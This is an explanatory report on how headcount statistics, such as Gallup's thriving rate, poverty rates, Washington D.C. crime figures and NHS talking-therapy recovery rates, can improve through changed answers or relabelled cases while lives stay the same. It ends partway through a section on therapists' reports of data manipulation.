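# How a headcount of wellbeing can improve when nobody's life has changed

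## What is a headcount indicator, and why is it easy to move?

A headcount indicator is the number or share of people or cases on one side of a cutoff. The poverty rate, for example, is the share of people whose income falls below a poverty line. Schools report the percentage of pupils who reach a "proficient" score, talking-therapy services in England report the percentage of patients who recover, and police forces report the number of serious crimes. Gallup, the American polling company, reports the percentage of adults who are "thriving". Each of these indicators applies a cutoff to something that varies by degree, such as income, skill, distress or harm, and depends only on how many people or cases fall on each side.

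Headcounts are popular because they are easy to understand. Most readers find "a third of adults are thriving" easier to interpret than "the average life rating is 5.9". But a headcount changes only when a person or record crosses the cutoff. A borderline case is a person or record so close to the cutoff that a small change of answer or label moves it across, which can change the count. A person far from the cutoff can gain or lose a great deal without changing the count. So a headcount can improve because lives improve, but also because some borderline people answered a little differently or someone filed some borderline records under another heading.

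### From a life to a percentage

Gallup measures life evaluation, which is a person's overall rating of their life, with a ladder developed by the social researcher Hadley Cantril. It asks people to imagine steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst. They say which step they stand on now and which they think they will stand on in about five years. Gallup then sorts respondents by a fixed rule. Anyone who answers 7 or more for now and 8 or more for five years ahead is "thriving", anyone who answers 4 or less on both is "suffering", and everyone else is "struggling".

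A headcount of wellbeing involves three steps. First, a person answers a question about their condition, which is how their life is actually going. Their answer becomes the recorded score, which may not match their condition. Second, a rule turns the recorded score into a label (in other fields, an official or a clinician does this). Third, a statistician counts the labels. Gallup (2026) explains in its annual economics report that its count leaves out anyone who skipped either question and weights the rest so that the sample matches the country's population.

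Press coverage can present a pollster's label as the respondents' own description. Chalfant (2026), in *Fewer young Americans are ‘thriving,’ poll finds*, wrote that 44% of Americans aged 18 to 29 "describe themselves as thriving", 20 points below the high of 2010. Respondents gave two numbers, which Gallup used to label them as thriving or not. Writing for Gallup about the same data, Witters (2026), in *Life Ratings of Young Adults Down 20 Points Since 2010*, used the more exact phrase "classified as".

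Gallup's latest worldwide figures, from interviews between April and December 2025, put the median country at 35% thriving. The United States stood at 49%, averaged over three years, and the 100 largest economies ranged from 6% in Zimbabwe to 70% in Denmark. According to Gallup's *More People Globally Living Better Lives*, the median country had 33% thriving in 2024, but only 28% of the world's adults were thriving, because populous countries such as India lower the worldwide share.

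The cutoffs involve judgement, but they are not arbitrary. Gallup used ladder answers from hundreds of thousands of people in more than 150 countries to compare how well different cutoffs separated respondents on other things they reported, such as health, mood and daily experiences. Thriving respondents report fewer health problems and less worry, and struggling respondents report more than twice as many sick days as thriving ones.

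But those are averages over very broad groups. Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* classed 60% of the world's adults as "struggling" in 2023. That group includes someone who rates their life today at 0 and expects a 5, as well as someone who rates it at 10 and expects a 7. Someone who answers 7 and 7 counts as struggling, while someone who answers 7 and 8 counts as thriving, and the group averages give no reason to think their lives differ much.

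Because the indicator combines two questions, quite different changes in people's answers can also produce similar percentages. The US thriving rate tied its record low of 46.4% in 2020 because people rated their current lives much lower, while their hopes for the future were near a record high. In the last quarter of 2025 the rate was almost as low, at 48.0%, down from 59.2% in June 2021. This time the fall came mostly from lower answers to the five-year question, according to Gallup's *American Optimism Slumps to Record Low*.

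### Five ways for the count to improve

Suppose the thriving share in some country rises by two percentage points. The simplest explanation is that people's lives changed. Some found work or got well, and their ratings rose from 6 to 7 as a result.

A headcount can change while people's lives stay the same, because their answers can shift. A reporting shift is a change in a person's answer that does not come from a change in the condition being measured. An earlier survey question, a friendly interviewer or a persuasive conversation the day before might each cause one.

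A label can also change when the person's life and answers have not. Reclassification means giving a case a different label, rightly or wrongly, under the existing rules. A police supervisor who moves an assault into a less serious category may be correcting a constable's mistake or hiding a serious crime. Reclassification is much easier with crime figures than in Gallup's survey, where it is almost impossible because a fixed rule turns two numbers into one of three labels and nobody has to make a judgment.

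People can leave the group that the statistic covers. Gallup's World Poll covers civilians aged 15 and over who live outside institutions, so a person who goes to prison drops out of the figure. So does a respondent who answers the first ladder question and refuses the second. If people on the bad side of the cutoff leave at a higher rate than people on the good side, the share on the good side goes up.

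The authority that publishes the figure can also move the cutoff. Illinois recently introduced new proficiency benchmarks for its school tests. The education research firm ECRA, in guidance for school boards on the Illinois Association of School Boards website, warned that local pass rates under the new benchmarks vary for reasons unrelated to the performance of pupils, schools or districts. A pupil can do significantly better than the national average in eighth-grade mathematics and still not count as proficient.

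This report is mainly about shifted answers and changed labels. They raise the count while people's lives, the group being counted and the cutoff stay the same, so someone who checks the published definitions will find nothing wrong.

### How far a small shift goes

Write a person's recorded score as a sum:

recorded score = condition + reporting shift

Now give everyone the same small shift, d, and leave their conditions alone. The people who cross the cutoff are those whose score was less than d below it. How many is that? Let f be the density of people at the cutoff, meaning the share of the population per point of score in that neighbourhood. Then

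change in the share above the cutoff ≈ d × f

The mean rises by d wherever people happen to stand. The headcount rises by an amount that depends on how crowded the cutoff is.

If scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 2 and the cutoff is at the mean, where the curve is highest, the density at the cutoff is 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.20 per point. Raising every score by 0.1 points then adds about 2 percentage points to the headcount. If the cutoff is 4 points above the mean, the density is only 0.027, and the same shift adds about a quarter of a percentage point. Two countries whose people became equally more generous in their answers could therefore show very different apparent improvements, depending on where their scores started relative to the cutoff.

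Gallup's cutoffs seem to run through a fairly crowded region. The global median scores for 2024 were 5.9 for life now and 7.2 for five years ahead, roughly one step short of the 7 and the 8. (The formula needs some care here, because a person has to clear both cutoffs. A higher answer about today does nothing for somebody who expects a 6 in five years.)

Because people can only answer the ladder question in whole steps, a shift of 0.1 means that about one person in ten answers a step higher than they otherwise would. In a country where Gallup interviews 1,000 people, a gain of 2 percentage points is 20 respondents. That is within the sampling error for a single country in a single year, which is at least 2.2 points either way. But sampling error averages out over more interviews because it is as likely to lower the figure as to raise it, while a shift that pushes everyone in the same direction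 does not. In the United States, 2 points is more than 5 million adults, based on Gallup's estimate that a 9.1-point fall in the share of optimistic Americans represented 24.5 million adults.

The formula assumes that everyone shifts equally, and they need not. Here is an invented survey of 1,000 people, in which the headcount is the share who answer 7 or more:

| Answer | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 or 10 |
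|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 170 | 80 |

At the start, 500 people are at 7 or above, so the headcount is 50%. If 50 of the people at 6 now answer 7, the headcount rises to 55%, which would be newsworthy for a national wellbeing figure. The mean rises by 0.05, which hardly anyone would notice. If instead all 150 people at the bottom move up one point, the mean rises by 0.15 and the headcount stays at 50%.

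The two figures can move in opposite directions. If the 50 people go from 6 to 7 as before, but 100 people in the lowest group each drop one step, the headcount still rises by 5 points while the mean falls by 0.05.

The change in the headcount therefore depends heavily on who moves. If one person in ten at every step goes up by one, about 100 people change their answers, but only the 20 who started at 6 cross the cutoff. Someone who could choose whose answers changed would need only those 20 to get the same 2-point rise. Dropouts or a new cutoff can raise the headcount by at least as much without anyone changing their answer. If 50 people from the lowest group leave the survey, 500 of the remaining 950 are at 7 or above, or 52.6%. Lowering the cutoff to 6 in the original sample raises the headcount to 70%.

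### Counting the poor and measuring their poverty

Economists who study poverty met this problem decades ago, because the ordinary poverty rate is a headcount. In the early 1970s they argued mostly about where to draw the poverty line. *Poverty* (Sen, 1976) addressed how to add up the people below it, and proposed a new measure to avoid some shortcomings of existing ones. *The Foster-Greer-Thorbecke Poverty Measures* (Foster, Greer and Thorbecke, 2010) describes two conditions Sen set for a poverty measure. It must rise when a poor person's income falls, and also when a poor person gives money to another poor person who is better off.

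A headcount fails both tests. If someone below the line loses half their income, the count doesn't change. A transfer from a poorer person to a better-off one can even lower the count, if the money lifts the recipient over the line, even though the poorer person now has less. Sen's own measure combined the headcount with the average shortfall among the poor and the inequality among them.

The family of measures that became standard comes from Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984), in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*. It grew out of a study of food poverty in Kenya, where survey data on how far each household fell short of its calorie needs made it possible to do more than count the hungry. Let n be the number of people in the population, z the poverty line and yᵢ the income of poor person i. That person's gap, as a fraction of the line, is (z − yᵢ)/z. The measure is

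Pα = (1/n) × Σ [(z − yᵢ)/z]^α

where the sum runs over the poor only. The analyst chooses α (alpha), which sets how much the depth of poverty counts. With α = 0 every poor person contributes exactly 1, however poor they are, and the result is the headcount ratio. With α = 1 each contributes their gap, and the result is the poverty gap. With α = 2 each contributes the square of their gap, so that a person whose gap is twice as large counts four times as much.

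In a group of ten people with a poverty line of 100, two are below the line, with incomes of 40 and 95. If the poorer one gives 5 to the other, their incomes become 35 and 100. A person exactly on the line does not count as poor, so the headcount ratio halves, from 20% to 10%. The poverty gap stays at 0.065 because the total shortfall is still 65. The squared gap rises from 0.036 to 0.042, so it is the only one of the three that meets Sen's condition that a poverty measure must rise when a poor person gives money to someone richer.

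The same idea applies to the invented survey, with 7 in place of the poverty line. Moving 50 people from 6 to 7 cuts the total shortfall by 50 steps, and lifting everyone at the bottom cuts it by 150, so the two changes rank in the opposite order on a gap measure from their order on the headcount. This assumes that a step is worth the same everywhere on the ladder, which is easier to defend for dollars than for answers about one's life. A gap measure also wouldn't stop anybody from shifting answers. Each false step would count as one step, whereas on a headcount most false steps count for nothing and the one that crosses the cutoff counts as a whole person.

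Headcounts survive despite their well-known faults partly because the alternatives are harder to use. According to Foster and his co-authors, the economist Anand applied Sen's measure to Malaysia in 1977 and found that its values did not convey much on their own, and that it could not break national poverty down by region or group. Anand went back to the headcount for those breakdowns, though the 1984 family of measures does allow them. In education, the Shanker Institute's *The Great Proficiency Debate* grants pass rates "a very legitimate role" in policy but calls them exceedingly crude, and recommends average scores wherever they are available, above all for following trends over time.

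The problem gets worse when someone tries to lower the headcount. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how a policymaker with a fixed budget, who knows exactly how poor everyone is, should spend it to reduce different measures of poverty. The headcount falls most if all the money goes to the richest of the poor, starting with whoever is closest to the line. The squared poverty gap falls most if it all goes to the poorest. The poverty gap falls by the same amount however the money is divided among the poor, as long as none of it takes anyone above the line.

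In one of Bourguignon and Fields's examples, ten of 100 people are below a poverty line of $20. One of the ten has 10 cents, eight have $10 each, and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, just enough to bring the person with $19.90 and one of those with $10 up to the line, which cuts the headcount from ten to eight. The person with 10 cents gets nothing. If the same money were spent from the bottom up, that person would end with about $10.02, but the headcount would stay at ten. In the model, the policymaker cannot take money from the poor. Bourguignon and Fields point out that if this were possible, taking from the poorest to lift those nearest the line would lower the headcount further.

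Their budget is money, but the same reasoning applies to time and effort. An hour of teaching, an attempt at persuasion or a supervisor's afternoon spent on crime reports will also change a headcount most if it goes to the cases closest to the cutoff.

Two laws from the 1970s describe the general danger. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

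Both laws had a large-scale test in American schools. The No Child Left Behind Act set a goal of making every pupil proficient, and most states judged their schools by the share of pupils above the cutoff. *Beyond the Bubble* (Ho, 2009) cited growing evidence that this encouraged teachers to concentrate on pupils near the cutoff, and that those pupils made disproportionate gains. This can happen without cheating, and those pupils may well have learned more. But raising a borderline pupil's score takes some teaching. When the people accountable for the figure also assign the labels, as police forces do with crime records, changing the label is easier.

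## How do officials relabel cases so that the count improves?

Many police forces use CompStat, a management system that makes the same people responsible for both the crime figures and the labels. The New York Police Department introduced it in 1994, and other cities copied it. At regular meetings, each precinct commander has to account to the department's leaders for the latest local crime figures. The system was meant to help police notice a run of burglaries within days and send officers there. But a commander who has to explain a bad figure next week can improve it either by preventing crimes, which is slow and uncertain, or by recording fewer of them under the headings that the leaders review.

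In Washington, D.C., the Metropolitan Police Department (2025) counts crimes under only nine headings: homicide, first- and second-degree sex abuse, assault with a dangerous weapon, robbery, burglary, motor vehicle theft, theft from a car, other theft, and arson. A report that contains several of these offences counts once, under whichever comes first on the list. Other offences are left out, so the total can exclude a beating that leaves someone badly hurt if the attacker had no weapon, even though it includes the theft of a bicycle.

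The list therefore works as a cutoff. Most listed offences closely resemble an unlisted one, and in a borderline case the two differ by a single disputed fact.

| Listed offence | Neighbour off the list | What the officer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | Endangerment with a firearm | Did the person shoot at somebody, or just fire recklessly? |
| Assault with a dangerous weapon | Felony assault | Did the attacker use something that counts as a dangerous weapon? |
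| Burglary | Unlawful entry | Did the intruder go in to commit a crime? |
| Theft | Taking property without right | Did the person mean to deprive the owner of it? |

### Keeping a crime off the list

The simplest method is to record a case under a neighbouring category. In an interview for the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), a Washington commander described seeing a burglary call come in and later finding it on the shift report as an unlawful entry and a theft. The written account would describe a person who came home to an open door and a television missing from the wall. Both labels were technically true, but the facts were those of a burglary. Theft is also a listed crime, so the total would not have changed in this example. The burglary figure would still have fallen, and commanders answer for each category's figure.

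Police can also downgrade violent crimes. WUSA9, a Washington television station, obtained internal documents from two officers who accused their superiors of rigging the statistics. According to one report, a man allegedly slashed a woman's face and neck in August 2019, putting her in hospital. The department recorded the attack as a lesser assault.

Where an offence depends on the value of the stolen property, an officer can downgrade it by recording a lower value. In New York, stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, a felony that counts among the city's major crimes. Stealing something cheaper is usually petit larceny, which does not. In a 2008 survey by the criminologists John Eterno and Eli Silverman, some retired senior New York officers described colleagues who searched eBay and other websites for a lower price than the victim had given. Checking prices can be legitimate,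 because the legal test is market value and a three-year-old laptop is worth less than its owner paid. It becomes suspicious when officers check only items valued slightly above $1,000.

Some of the retired officers also said that commanders or their aides went to crime scenes to persuade victims to change their account or not to file a complaint. This leaves much less evidence than a wrong label does. If the victim's account changes before anyone writes it down, the label matches the account, and if the victim doesn't file a complaint, there is no report.

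A police force can also use a category that the public report leaves out. In Washington the usual one was "taking property without right". The Washington Free Beacon described records from a lawsuit by Charlotte Djossou, a former police sergeant who accused the department of misclassifying offences. In March 2019 a captain in the city's Fourth District emailed officers asking them to reclassify minor thefts under that heading. Another sergeant told internal investigators about emailed directives from the district's managers. After the directives went out, reports in the category rose to six times their earlier number. The city settled the lawsuit in August 2025.

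### What retired New York officers remembered

Silverman and Eterno, a former New York police captain, tried to find out with a second survey in 2012 whether cases like these were common or the work of a few bad managers. They emailed an anonymous questionnaire to 4,069 retired officers of all ranks, and 1,962 answered. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2016) analysed the answers of 1,770 of them, comparing officers who had retired before CompStat, in its early years, and from 2002 onwards.

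The most recent retirees reported the most pressure to downgrade crimes. In preliminary results Eterno and Silverman released in 2012, more than half of those who had retired since 2002 said they personally knew of manipulated crime reports. Of those who knew of any, more than 80% said they knew of at least three instances.

The police department rejected the criminologists' claims. When their first survey came out, police spokesman Paul Browne cited the department's own audits and an analysis by New York University researchers who had found the figures reliable.

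Officers who left the force in 1985 were recalling events from decades before the survey, so forgetting could explain some of the difference between periods. Officers with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. The survey also doesn't measure how many reports were altered, since ten officers from one station might all remember the same one.

However, non-response alone does not explain away the result. Suppose recent retirees replied at the same rate as everyone else, about 48%, and none of those who didn't reply knew of any manipulation. About a quarter of all recent retirees on the mailing list would still have known of some, which is a lot if only a few rogue precincts were doing it.

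Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York police officer in Brooklyn's 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his superiors, and the New York Police Department's own investigators later confirmed that officers there had downgraded crimes and failed to file reports. In 2013 a committee of former prosecutors that the police commissioner had appointed concluded that misclassification might have an appreciable effect on some of the city's reported crime rates. The committee did not estimate how many crimes were involved.

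### Washington, 2025 and 2026

The Washington scandal started in May 2025, when the police department put Michael Pulliam, commander of its 3rd District, on paid leave over suspicious changes to crime data. Pulliam denied wrongdoing. News4 (2025), the local NBC station, broke the story in July. On August 11 President Trump cited it while taking temporary control of the city's police, and within weeks the US Attorney for D.C. and the Republican-led House Oversight Committee had opened investigations. From then on, both parties had a strong interest in whether the labels turned out to be accurate.

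The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff published their interim report on December 14, based on interviews with eight unnamed current and suspended district commanders. Earlier chiefs had held one crime briefing a week. Pamela Smith, who became chief in 2023, held two a week in person and three by video. One commander told the committee about being called to the front after about 13 robberies within a day, and feeling like the person who had committed them. The same commander said Smith's team got more upset about a rise in listed crimes than about a rise in unlisted ones.

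Smith also wanted to hear about listed crimes before officers classified them. One commander recalled phoning in a shooting in which nobody was hit as an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior called back and said it sounded like endangerment with a firearm. The commander asked whether that was a question or an order. The superior replied that an executive assistant chief had said it was endangerment, and the shooting was recorded that way.

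Prosecutors had meanwhile written their own draft report, dated December 10, which leaked. According to News4, they checked 191 reports of aggravated assault and judged about 33% of them misclassified. They also judged 68% of the reports that officers had labelled "pending investigation" to be misclassified, including some that were really robberies and assaults. They partly blamed a "coercive culture" at the briefings.

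US Attorney Jeanine Pirro then announced the result of her office's review of almost 6,000 reports and interviews with more than 50 witnesses. She found that "a significant number" of the reports were mislabeled and made crime look lower than it was, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*. She did not give the number and said the conduct did not amount to a crime.

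On December 19 the House Oversight Committee's Democrats responded with *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), a report drawn from the same eight interviews. In it, the commanders said that crime really had fallen since 2023 and that labels often change for good reasons. One denied feeling any pressure to downgrade. Another pointed out that hiding crime would be self-defeating, because the chief would move officers out of a district that looked safe.

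The Democrats also defended the newer offences that the city council had placed between serious and minor ones. One commander thought that most cases of endangerment with a firearm would previously have been classified as "unlawful discharge", which is less serious. If so, officers were using the new label to classify cases as more serious, which did not reduce the listed count.

These two sets of quotations are mostly compatible, because crime can fall while officials exaggerate the fall. The same commander said that crime was nowhere near its 2023 level and described the phone call about the shooting. But the Democrats also wrote that the commanders "consistently" denied pressure to change classifications. That is hard to reconcile with the Republican extracts, in which this commander answers a question about such pressure with "there is always pressure". The Republicans had not released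 the full transcripts when the Democrats wrote, so readers could not check the context of either side's quotations.

The most detailed evidence comes from a 554-page report that the department's internal affairs investigators finished in spring 2026. The department kept the report private, and House Republicans subpoenaed it in May, according to Axios' *Comer subpoenas D.C. police for crime data manipulation report* (2026). By then the department had served termination notices on 13 officials.

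The Washington Times (2026) reported the contents a few days later. Investigators linked 19 officers to the misconduct. They found that Pulliam had reclassified 157 offences, which Pulliam said was to make the records accurate. Captain George Donigian had downgraded 360 theft reports to taking property without right. He admitted this was improper and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". A lieutenant said everyone knew the 7th District was "cooking the books" under LaShay Makal, who was among the 13 and later became an assistant chief.

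Investigators found that Smith's treatment of subordinates had seriously damaged the department, but they did not find that she had personally told anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds ‘Systemic Breakdown’ in D.C Police’s Crime Reporting*. She did not speak to the investigators. She had announced her resignation in December 2025, giving family reasons, and said in her farewell speech that she would never "compromise my integrity for a few crime numbers".

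Newsday (2026) reported that by late July 2026, 11 of the 13 officials were still on administrative leave and the other two had left the department. The city's inspector general had just described a "prolonged, systemic breakdown" in the department's controls, but had not tested whether the crime figures were right.

### How many cases, and how much difference?

We know that officials wrongly downgraded hundreds of reports because one captain admitted to 360. Other counts are allegations. The Washington Examiner's *MPD removes top officials in department restructuring* reports that Tatjana Savoy, the 2nd District's commander, is accused of reclassifying 390 thefts. Some of those could be the same reports as Donigian's, so adding the figures together could count them twice. Pirro gave no number and the inspector general did not test accuracy, so there is no reliable total for the city.

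The percentages from the prosecutors' draft are also easy to misread. A third of 191 reports is about 63, but aggravated assault is not one of the nine listed offences, and a report wrongly filed as aggravated assault is not necessarily a hidden assault with a dangerous weapon. The House Oversight Committee Democrats, citing the same draft, counted only ten aggravated assaults that officers should have recorded as assaults with a dangerous weapon. They also counted six wrong uses of endangerment with a firearm, none of which should have been recorded as an assault with a dangerous weapon. The draft is better evidence of sloppy records than of officers hiding armed assaults on a large scale.

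The department reported 35% less violent crime in 2024 than in 2023. If violence had stayed level, officials would have had to hide more than one in every three violent offences by relabelling them. The documented thefts don't affect this figure, because the violent-crime total excludes theft. Officials could have invented the whole fall only by downgrading far more robberies and armed assaults than anyone has shown.

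Murders are the best check, because they are hard to relabel. D.C. homicides fell by 32% in 2024. In FactCheck.org's *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), the crime analyst Jeff Asher called the city's murder figures "very reliable". They nearly matched what the police department sent to the FBI, and their trend closely followed the Gun Violence Archive and the health department's record of firearm injuries. Asher thought the police department's public website was probably overstating the overall decline in crime, though this did not seem to affect its reports to the FBI. He noted that such gaps more often have a benign cause than a corrupt one.

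Asher doubted that a single commander could explain the gap, since reported robberies had fallen fairly evenly across the city's districts. Pressure from headquarters could still explain it, because it would reach every district at once.

Gregg Pemberton, the head of the police union, accepted that crime might have fallen but called the official figures "preposterous". He took the 35% fall in 2024 and a further 25% fall in 2025 to mean a drop of more than 60%. The second fall applies only to the 65% that remained after the first, so the claimed drop since 2023 was about 51%, which is still very large.

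By mid-May 2026, when the investigations were public, police data for the year showed killings down 36% and robberies down 26%, but assaults with a dangerous weapon up 37%, according to The Washington Times. Armed assaults may really have become more common while killings became rarer. But the data would also look like this if officers had stopped recording armed assaults as something else, in which case the increase would come from more accurate records.

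Violent crime in Washington probably fell a lot after 2023, and the public figures probably made the fall look bigger than it was, though nobody has shown how much bigger.

### Trolleys, ambulances and waiting lists

Hospitals have done similar things with waiting times. In the early 2000s the British government set targets for England's emergency departments. Patients were to spend no more than four hours there, and those whom doctors had decided to admit were to wait no more than 12 hours on a trolley for a bed.

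Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, collected examples of how hospitals met targets for bed waits on paper. Some put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. In the best-known version of the story, staff took the wheels off first. Either way, the patient stayed in the same corridor but no longer counted as waiting for a bed.

Some hospitals also kept patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours, because the clock started only when the patient came in. This did more harm than a false label, because the waiting ambulance crews couldn't answer other emergency calls.

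The recent argument over England's waiting list for planned treatment is harder to judge. Hospitals regularly check the list and remove entries that should not be there, a process called validation. In 2025 NHS England, the body that ran the health service, organised "validation sprints" and paid hospitals for removing extra entries. Critics saw this as a way to shorten the list without treating anybody. NHS England says validation is long-standing good practice that removes duplicates and people who have died, have been treated elsewhere or no longer want treatment, which frees appointments for patients who still need them.

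Outsiders struggle to settle the matter because, as the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, has pointed out, the monthly statistics do not report all of these removals. Analysts have to work them out from what is left over:

unreported removals = list at start + new cases − completed cases − list at end

If a waiting list starts the month with 1,000 entries, gains 200, loses 180 to completed treatment and ends with 990, then 30 entries were removed for some other reason. These figures don't show whether the 30 were duplicates, whose removal corrected the count, or people still in pain who lost their place in the queue because they missed a text message.

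### Telling a correction from a downgrade

A changed label is not in itself evidence of wrongdoing. Witnesses lie, victims take back what they said, and a camera may show that a robbery never happened. Legal Insurrection's *D.C. Officers Accuse Superiors of Downplaying Violent Crime Stats* (2025) reprints a Washington Post passage in which criminologists say that classification is often subjective and that officers can honestly disagree about whether a weapon was potentially deadly.

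A reader can first check whether a file's final label fits the facts written underneath it. The label for the missing television doesn't fit, because the account describes a burglary, and a reader can see that without knowing who chose the label or why. The shooting is harder to judge because "nobody was hit" is compatible with both offences. The file would need evidence of where the gun was pointing, such as a witness statement, a video or a bullet hole near someone's head.

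The next thing to check is what changed between the first label and the second. An honest correction normally adds something to the file, such as new footage, a dated second statement or a note explaining which part of the legal definition was missing. If a senior officer who never visited the scene lowers the offence and the file contains the same evidence as before, the new label probably prevailed because of the officer's rank. But the senior officer might know the law better than the constable, so the explanation needs to be in the file.

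This comparison requires two labels. Under Smith's procedure, commanders had to discuss a listed crime with their superiors before anyone classified it, so the file contains only the label chosen after that discussion and shows no change. An investigator would have to go back to evidence that the discussion could not alter, such as the recording of the emergency call, body camera footage or the victim's own account. Likewise, when a victim withdrew a complaint, only the victim can say whether they did so freely or because the commander visited them.

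A single case file seldom shows why an official chose a label. A tired officer can record a burglary as an unlawful entry by mistake, and a commander desperate for a lower figure can pick a lesser label that happens to be correct. Donigian's motive is known because he confessed. Without a confession, an investigator has to check many files to see whether the mistakes lower the count much more often than they raise it. Inspectors who audit crime recording in England and Wales use large samples of cases for the same reason.

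## What happens when therapy is judged by how many patients drop below a cutoff?

England's public therapy services apply a fixed rule to numbers the patient supplies. This removes most of the room for relabelling that exists in crime figures, where an official chooses the label. But the staff who are accountable for the result still see the patient every week, and they influence who gets treatment and when it ends.

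NHS Talking Therapies treats adults with depression or anxiety disorders, often with a short course of cognitive behavioural therapy. It started in 2008 as Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) and took its present name in 2023. In the year to March 2026 it received 1.81 million referrals, and 674,683 referrals ended in a completed course of treatment, according to NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026). The recovery rate was 50.1%.

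### From nine questions to "recovered"

On the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, patients report how often in the past two weeks they have had each of nine problems, such as poor sleep or feeling hopeless. Each answer scores from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so the total runs from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 measures anxiety the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21.

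Patients fill in two questionnaires at every session, the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety. Under NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression Manual* (2018, updated 2024), a patient who scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9, or 8 or more on the GAD-7, is at "caseness", meaning that their symptoms are severe enough to count as a clinical case. Patients count as recovered if they start at caseness on either questionnaire and finish below the cutoff on both.

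A patient with little anxiety who goes from 10 to 9 on the PHQ-9 counts as recovered. A change in one answer can be enough, such as having trouble sleeping on "several days" instead of "more than half the days". A patient who goes from 21 to 11 does not count as recovered, although they started with severe depression and their score fell by almost half.

NHS England also publishes a measure based on the size of the change. The same person in the same state will answer a questionnaire slightly differently on different days, and a reliable change is one larger than this measurement error would be expected to produce. The usual formula is

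smallest reliable change = 1.96 × SD × √2 × √(1 − r)

where SD is the standard deviation of people's scores and r is the questionnaire's reliability, from 0 to 1. The √2 is there because the first and last scores both contain error, and error alone would exceed the result only about one time in 20. If the standard deviation were 5 and the reliability 0.84, the formula would give 5.5, which means 6 in whole points.

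The NHS requires 6 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7. A patient shows reliable improvement if at least one score falls by that much and the other doesn't rise by that much. Reliable recovery means both recovery and reliable improvement. Here is how five invented patients would count if their anxiety score stayed at 5 throughout:

| PHQ-9, start to end | Recovery | Reliable improvement | Reliable recovery |
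|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 14 to 9 | Yes | No | No |
| 15 to 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 16 to 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 21 to 11 | No | Yes | No |

### Which patients make a service look good?

Researchers compared the rules using the records of 7,064 patients whom one IAPT service treated between January 2009 and February 2012. For each rule, they kept only the patients who could in principle succeed under it, which left more than 6,000 each time. They then grouped these patients by how depressed they were at the start of treatment.

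| Starting PHQ-9 score | Success on the recovery rule | Success on the reliable-change rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (5 to 9) | 61.5% | 21.1% |
| Moderate (10 to 14) | 48.6% | 34.4% |
| Moderately severe (15 to 19) | 35.3% | 41.1% |
| Severe (20 to 27) | 22.9% | 40.6% |

On the recovery rule, the mildest patients do best and the most severe do worst. On the reliable-change rule the order more or less reverses. Anxiety scores gave the same picture. (The researchers asked for more than the NHS does: a fall of at least 6 points on the PHQ-9 and also at least 5 on the GAD-7. The NHS's own rule would have passed more people.)

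Part of this comes from the scoring rules and has little to do with therapy. Patients in the "mild" row were already below the depression cutoff and counted as cases only because of their anxiety, so to recover they needed only their anxiety score to fall below its cutoff while their depression score stayed below its own. Under the reliable-change rule, somebody who starts at 6 has to reach zero to count as improved. Neither column, then, shows whom therapy helps most.

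But a manager can see which patients raise the recovery rate without knowing who benefits most. At these rates, a service that treats 100 people from the mild row and 100 from the severe row would have a recovery rate of 42%. If it treated 150 mild patients and 50 severe ones instead, the rate would rise to 52%, even if no therapist had improved. The same switch would lower the success rate under the reliable-change rule from 31% to 26%.

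These records show that an incentive to game the measure exists, but nothing in them suggests that the service did so. They also predate April 2018, when a national scheme began linking services' payments to outcomes. The researchers pointed out that a service could respond to the incentive without anyone deciding to, if staff gradually learned which referrals tended to go well.

Some evidence counts against a wholesale shift towards easy cases. According to NHS England, patients whose main problem was depression started with an average PHQ-9 score of 17.2 in 2022–23, well above the cutoff. But an average for one year can't rule out a gradual shift, or a few services that choose easier patients.

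The 2018 payment scheme dealt with the 10-to-9 problem by paying nothing for a patient's clinical outcome unless the improvement was reliable. If the patient also recovered, the service earned the full amount. If not, it earned an amount in proportion to how far the patient had moved towards recovery. The patient who went from 21 to 11 had covered 10 of the 12 points needed to get below the cutoff, so the service would earn most of the money. Economists do something similar when they replace a poverty headcount with a poverty gap. The scheme also shifts the incentive towards treating more severe patients, which may be what a health service wants, but IAPT's founders did not design the programme mainly for the most severe cases.

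### What therapists said their managers wanted

Choosing patients changes who gets counted. The more serious accusation is that staff changed the answers.

In a 2019 survey of 650 IAPT workers by Elizabeth Cotton, a psychotherapist and researcher, 41% said they had been asked to manipulate data about patients' progress. *Mental health services in the England are being 'Uberised'* (Cotton, 2021) describes managers who encouraged therapists to coach patients towards positive answers on the questionnaires given around each session, and to repeat a questionnaire until the answers were good enough.

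The British Sociological Association (2021), which hosted the conference where Cotton presented the survey, reported other examples. When patients stopped coming without telling anyone, managers encouraged therapists to fill in the data sheets for them and record a good outcome. One therapist said a manager had advised that "I could complete forms on behalf of clients to get the best results". Another reported being told not to upload an extra questionnaire that showed a specific anxiety disorder, so that the patient could be discharged and counted as recovered.

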